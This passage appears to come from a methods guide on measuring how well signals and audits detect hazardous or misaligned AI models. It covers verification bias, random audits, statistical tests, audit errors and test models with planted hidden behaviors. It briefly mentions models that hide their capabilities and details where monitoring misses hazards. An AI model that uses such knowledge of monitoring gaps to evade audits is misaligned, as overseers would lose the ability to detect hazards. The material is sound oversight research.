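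Dong could not compare Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra at the same false-flag rate, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 flags 3.3% of correct functions under the stricter rule and 34.0% under the looser one, with no rule in between. A rough comparison is possible by applying the stricter rule to a random 48% of functions and the looser one to the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would then flag 19.3% of the correct functions, the same as GPT-5.6 Terra under the looser rule, and catch 32.6% of the defective ones, compared with 34.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra. So the two auditors are nearly tied at the same false-flag rate, and the large differences in the table come mostly from how readily each one reports a problem and calls it serious.

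Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because Dong ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a setting that made its answers almost the same every time, so asking it eight times helped little. After one reading, GPT-5.6 Terra's lead under the stricter rule was 10 percentage points instead of 26.

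## Estimating the measures from few and selectively audited models

Dong knew in advance which of the 260 functions were defective. An organization that screens AI models learns whether a model is hazardous only by auditing it, and it mostly audits models that the old score has flagged. This selective auditing makes the old score look better than it is and hides what a new signal could add. Even if the organization audited every model, so few may be hazardous that chance could explain the difference between two rules.

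### Verification bias

Suppose the organization in the running example audits only the 150 models flagged by the old rule. It finds 30 hazardous models, so it correctly estimates the yield at 20%. But all 30 were flagged, so the detection rate appears to be 100% instead of 60%. The false-flag rate also appears to be 100%, because every model it knows to be sound was flagged too.

Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when a test result influences which patients get the definitive examination. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the yield stays unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets examined. If staff also audit models because of a tip, or skip flagged models they consider harmless, the yield can also be wrong.

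The bias also makes new signals look worse than they are. If the organization tests the new rule on its existing audit records, the rule flags 27 of the 30 known hazardous models. The records don't include the nine hazardous models that only the new rule would catch, so the rule seems to lose three detections and gain none, when it really gains six overall. No signal can beat the old rule in this test, because the old rule flagged all 30.

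*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 medical studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had unrecognized verification bias. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies. The same mistake is easy to make with AI-generated labels. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model labels job postings as remote or not. Someone who read only the postings labeled "remote" would have found the label almost always right. But in groups of similar postings where remote work was common, up to 26% of those without the label were also remote.

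### Random audits of unflagged models

More audits of flagged models can't solve this problem. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible worlds, one where all 850 unflagged models are sound and one where all 850 are hazardous. Audits of the 150 flagged models give identical results in both worlds, so a method that uses only those results can't rule out that all 850 unflagged models are hazardous.

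The organization could instead trust its risk estimates. If they are calibrated, about 20 of the 850 models would be hazardous. But the organization has no audits in that range of scores to check the calibration.

The remedy is to audit some unflagged models at random. If each has a 5% chance of selection, the organization does about 43 extra audits. It counts every hazardous model it finds as 20, the inverse of the selection chance. Over many repetitions, the estimated number of missed models would average 20, which is correct. A single round can be far off:

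| Hazardous models found | Chance of this result | Estimated number missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 20 | 60% |
| 2 | 19% | 40 | 43% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 60 or more | 33% or less |

The chance of finding none of the 20 is 0.95^20, or 36%. An organization that finds none should report an upper limit rather than an estimate of zero. If 43 random audits find no hazardous model, the exact method that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use gives 95% confidence that the old rule missed no more than 55. The detection rate could therefore be as low as 35%. To show that the old rule missed fewer than ten, the organization would need about 220 random audits that find no hazardous model. Choosing the audits more cleverly wouldn't help much, because any valid method needs a number of audits roughly proportional to the number of unflagged models divided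 by the number of misses to be ruled out.

In medicine, the standard correction for verification bias comes from a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 patients scanned for cancer. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find 50 cancers. They biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find five. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling each group to full size gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the corrected detection rate is 57%.

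The corrected figure depends heavily on those five cancers. It would have been 77% if the doctors had found two, and 87% if they had found one. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 patients in which doctors verified about 10%. In five repetitions, the corrected AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, although the true value was 0.75. They calculate that such a study is about as precise as one with 100 patients, all verified.

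The correction also assumes that only the test result can affect which cases are verified. Random selection guarantees this, but an organization that audits unflagged models because someone is suspicious of them can't assume it. When several signals influence which models are audited, the weights must reflect all of them. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three screening tests by using the verified cases to estimate how many unverified ones have the disease. In an example from *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, 109 of the 111 patients with a particular pair of scores on two tests had a verified diagnosis, so each of the 109 counts as 111/109 patients.

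Brom's *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (October 2026) uses random reviews for the same reason. It studies AI classifiers that decide alone when their confidence is high enough and otherwise pass the decision to a person. The decisions passed to people are the uncertain ones, so their error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate among the automated decisions. Brom therefore has people also review a uniformly random 5% of the automated decisions, and uses only these reviews to monitor for a drop in accuracy.

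### Favoring models just below the threshold

Random audits can give some models a higher chance of selection than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest is more likely to sample content with a high risk score or many views, and it then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection.

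For the 850 unflagged models, the bell curves assumed earlier put about nine of the 20 missed models among the 150 just below the threshold and the other 11 among the remaining 700. The table compares three ways to use about the same number of audits:

| Chance of audit, 150 models just below the threshold | Chance of audit, other 700 | Expected audits | Chance of finding no missed models | Standard deviation of the estimated number missed |
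|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 43 | 36% | 19.5 |
| 9% | 4% | 42 | 27% | 18.8 |
| 20% | 1.9% | 43 | 11% | 24.6 |

Auditing 20% of the models just below the threshold is the best way to find a missed model but gives the least reliable estimate of how many were missed. A single hazardous model found among the other 700 would add 53 to that estimate. Dobi and colleagues describe the same tradeoff and recommend favoring high-risk content only as much as needed to find enough violations.

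Every model must have some chance of selection. Pinterest ensures this by adding a small constant to each item's risk score.

### Auditing only the models that change status

If the organization only wants to know which of two rules is better, it can skip most of these audits. The difference in net benefit depends only on the 102 models that one rule flags and the other doesn't. The organization has already audited 28 of them under the old rule, so it needs 74 more audits, compared with 850 to audit every unflagged model. It could do this by auditing every model that either rule flags during a trial period, for a total of 224 audits.

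The trial would show that the new rule adds six detections and 40 false flags, which is enough to calculate the gain in net benefit. It would also show that the new rule finds 20% more hazardous models than the old one (36 versus 30). But it wouldn't give either rule's detection rate, or the NRI, because it wouldn't identify the 11 hazardous models that both rules miss. Ceross and Zhu (2026) make a similar point in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* about comparing a model before and after updates. Cases on which the two versions agree cancel out of the difference in their error rates, but calculating either version's own rate requires all the cases.

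The same design works for comparing two scores with equal audit capacity. The evaluator then needs results only for the models on one list of 150 but not the other.

### Could the difference be chance?

Of the 12 hazardous models that change status, nine gain an audit and three lose one. If the two rules were equally good at catching hazardous models, each of the 12 would be equally likely to gain or lose an audit. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would then happen 15% of the time (*p* = 0.15). This is the exact McNemar test, which Brom also uses to compare two proportions measured on the same items.

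Among the sound models, 65 gain an audit and 25 lose one. A split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The organization therefore has strong evidence that the new rule causes more false flags, but not that it finds more hazardous models. If the three-to-one ratio among hazardous models held, the organization would need to screen roughly 1,700 models to get a split of about 15 to 5, which would bring *p* below 0.05.

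The next table gives approximate 95% intervals for the change from the old rule to the new one, assuming the organization knows the status of all 1,000 models. The AUROC row compares the two underlying scores and uses the bell-curve assumption.

| Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | +12 points | −1 to 25 |
| False-flag rate | +4.2 points | 2.3 to 6.1 |
| Yield | −1.6 points | −5.5 to 2.3 |
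| NRI | 0.078 | −0.06 to 0.21 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 models, 10% threshold | +1.6 | −5 to 8 |
| AUROC | +0.02 | −0.01 to 0.05 |

About nine-tenths of the variance in the net benefit figure comes from the 12 hazardous models, even though 90 sound ones also change status, so adding sound models to the test would hardly narrow the interval. Auditing a random half of the 74 newly flagged models, and counting each result twice, would take 37 fewer audits but widen the interval to about −8 to 11.

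An interval that includes zero doesn't justify keeping the old rule or show that the two rules are equally good. If the organization has to choose now and the signal is almost free, the new rule is still the better choice at a 10% threshold. Brom recommends deciding in advance what difference would be too small to matter, and calling two methods equivalent only if the whole interval for their difference is within that margin.

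### Why standard tests for the NRI mislead

The usual tests for an improvement assume that the estimate would follow a bell curve if the study were repeated many times. This assumption often fails when a signal adds little. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* cites research showing that the AUROC gain from a useless signal has a highly skewed distribution, which invalidates the standard DeLong test for comparing a score with an extended version of itself. The distribution of the continuous NRI can have two peaks. In the paper's own simulations, intervals based on the bell curve were appropriate only for strong signals.

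A statistically significant NRI can also be trivially small. *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement* cites a warning that values below 0.01 may be significant, and recommends showing the uncertainty in the NRI's two parts together instead of testing their sum. In its example, researchers add family history to a diabetes risk score for 21,846 people, 727 of whom developed the disease. The NRI is 0.062 for people who developed diabetes (95% interval 0.022 to 0.102) and 0.038 for those who didn't (0.032 to 0.044). The first interval is more than six times as wide because it depends on far fewer people.

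The plausible values of the two parts, plotted against each other, form an ellipse. In the running example, the ellipse excludes the point where the new rule changes neither part, so a joint test would be highly significant. But that significance comes mostly from the extra false flags, which count against the new rule.

### Bootstrapping by model

Evaluators can avoid the bell-curve assumption by bootstrapping. They draw 1,000 models at random from the 1,000 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. They calculate the difference between the two rules in this new sample and repeat the process, typically thousands of times. The percentile bootstrap interval spans the middle 95% of the results. In the simulations above, it performed reasonably well and was the narrowest interval in nearly every scenario.

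Each draw must take a whole model, with both of its scores and all of its transcripts. Transcripts from one model tend to resemble each other, so drawing them separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. With *m* transcripts per model and a correlation of *c* between them, the sample is worth only as much as

number of transcripts / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *c*)

independent transcripts. At a correlation of 0.5, the 100 runs on five benign models by Egler and colleagues would be worth about ten. Fine-tuned versions of the same base model may also behave alike, in which case evaluators should draw whole families of models.

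*TriDrive* (2026), a study of systems that monitor drivers, follows this approach. The researchers resampled whole drivers instead of single events, and used the same 2,000 resamples for each system to keep the comparisons paired.

The bootstrap can't reveal hazards that are missing from the data. If the random audits find no missed models, no resample will contain one either, so the interval for the detection rate will run from 100% to 100%. In that case, evaluators should use the exact upper limit described above.

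They should also choose the type of interval before seeing the results. In one setting, Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of whether updating a model had changed the gap in detection rates between two groups. Switching from percentile intervals to basic intervals, another common type, raised the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. The share of intervals that contained the true value fell from 92% to 85%. The data, bootstrap draws and interval widths were the same for both types.

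### Audits that make mistakes

All these calculations treat audit results as the truth. If an audit finds a hazard with probability *s* and wrongly accuses a sound model with probability *u*, the share of models that auditors call hazardous is a mixture of correct and false accusations. Dobi and colleagues recover the true share with a standard formula, the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true share = (measured share − *u*) / (*s* − *u*)

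Suppose audits find 60% of hazards and wrongly accuse 5% of sound models. If the organization audited all 850 unflagged models, it would expect to identify 12 of the 20 hazardous ones and accuse about 42 sound ones, about 54 in total. Applying the formula to this total gives the correct figure of 20 hazardous models. But if the organization believed that the false accusation rate *u* was 4%, it would estimate 35 missed models, and if it believed 6%, only five. It would have to know *u* to within a fraction of a percentage point, which would take thousands of audits of sound models.

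Small error rates matter this much because hazards are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of detected violations false. The most practical remedy for audits is probably to have a second team examine every model in which the first team reports a hazard. This removes many false positives with modest extra work, but it doesn't find the hazards that the first team missed.

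Auditors also shouldn't know which rule flagged a model. If they search harder in models with a high new signal, they will find more hazards there, and the signal will seem better than it is. An organization that wants the signal to guide its auditors can show it to them after they record a first verdict.

### Disputed definitions

For some hazards, experts may disagree even after a thorough audit, and more audits won't settle the disagreement. Whether a model is misaligned, for example, can depend on why it did something. A model that gives a wrong answer about its own capabilities may be hiding them or may be mistaken, and the transcript may not show which.

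The definition of misalignment can change which rule is better. Suppose three of the nine hazardous models only the new rule catches are hazardous under a broad definition but not a narrow one. Under the narrow definition, the new rule adds a net three detections and 43 false flags. At a 10% threshold, its effect on net benefit changes from +1.6 per 1,000 models to −1.8.

The organization should therefore write down its definition before the audits begin and have at least two auditors classify each model independently. It can then report the results under both definitions, along with how often the auditors disagreed. If the new rule is better under both, the choice of definition doesn't affect this decision.

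### Test models built to be hazardous

Researchers can build hazardous models on purpose, which avoids both the shortage of such models and the uncertainty about which models are hazardous. They know what they planted in each model and can make as many as their budget allows. But a signal may detect how the researchers built the models instead of what makes them hazardous.

Brom found a clear example of this in a classifier that had learned to distinguish fake Portuguese news articles from real ones. It was right about 98% of the time on held-out articles from the collection it was trained on, but removing the punctuation lowered its accuracy by 34 percentage points. The fake articles in the collection contained more quotation marks and exclamation marks, and the real ones contained more commas and hyphens. The held-out articles had the same pattern, so testing on them couldn't reveal that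 the classifier relied on punctuation.

A probe trained on constructed hazardous models could fail in the same way, for example by detecting traces of fine-tuning that the sound models in the test lack. Researchers can guard against this by giving the sound models the same kind of fine-tuning with harmless content. They can also fit the score without the models built by one method, then test it on those models. A large drop in detection would suggest that the score depends on how the models were built.

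The number of different hazards matters more than the number of models. The 56 models in AuditBench share 14 hidden behaviors. These aren't a random sample of all behaviors of that kind, since researchers choose hazards they can think of and know how to create. Even if they were, and a signal recognized all 14, the evaluator could be 95% confident only that it recognizes at least 81% of all such behaviors.

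Weighting can correct a test set that contains too many models with one type of hazard and too few with another, but it cannot make up for a type that is missing. *TriDrive* gives the same warning about groups of driving data that were never sampled. Real hazardous models found through random audits are therefore worth keeping as a separate test set, even if there are only a few.

### Fitting and testing on different models

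The new score weights and combines several signals. If evaluators choose the weights using the same models they test the score on, the score will fit accidental patterns in those models and appear better than it is.

Choosing among many signals has the same effect. Suppose a developer tries 20 useless signals, each with a true AUROC of 0.5, on 50 hazardous and 950 sound models. The best of the 20 will have a measured AUROC of about 0.58 on average, but its expected AUROC on new models is still 0.5.

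The simplest protection is to fit the score on some models and test it on others, but with only 50 hazardous models, an even split leaves 25 for the test. Cross-validation wastes less data. The evaluator divides the models into five groups, fits the score on four and applies it to the fifth, repeating this until every model has a score from a fit that excluded it. Related models belong in the same group, because a fine-tuned copy of a model used for fitting is hardly a new case. Within each round, the evaluator must also repeat every choice that used audit results, such as which signals to include.

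Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari apply the same principle to random audits. A developer may study the missed models and improve the score, but can't use those audits to certify the improved version. Even learning whether a score passed reveals some information about the test. The developer needs fresh audits, or a plan for repeated testing that it set before seeing any results.

### Rechecking after a change

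A test result applies to models like those in the test. Brom used English data to set a confidence threshold above which one classifier's decisions should be right at least 95% of the time. When Brom applied this threshold in 51 other languages and regional versions, the decisions above it met the target in only eight. Accuracy above the threshold was 96.2% in English, so a drop of just over one percentage point was enough to miss the target.

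Small random samples can be slow to reveal such a change. In another experiment, Brom altered a stream of requests partway through, either by adding new kinds of requests or by changing which answers were correct. The random 5% reviews gave the monitoring system only about 25 results per 500 requests. The system typically began its first retraining 1,924 requests after new kinds of requests were added and 2,792 requests after the correct answers changed. Resetting the confidence threshold after every 500 requests kept accuracy on target more often, but people had to label two to four times as many decisions.

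An organization that audits AI models has even less data. If the number of missed models doubled from 20 to 40, it would find two on average in its 43 random audits instead of one, a difference it couldn't distinguish from chance. It therefore can't wait for the random audits to show that a signal has stopped working. It should repeat the comparison of the two rules whenever it adopts a new model family or training method, or changes how it conducts audits.

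Before the new audits are complete, the organization can check from the scores alone whether their distribution has shifted. But the distribution could stay the same even if hazardous models in the new family receive low scores. To test for this, the organization can plant known hazards in a few models from that family and check whether those models still receive high scores.
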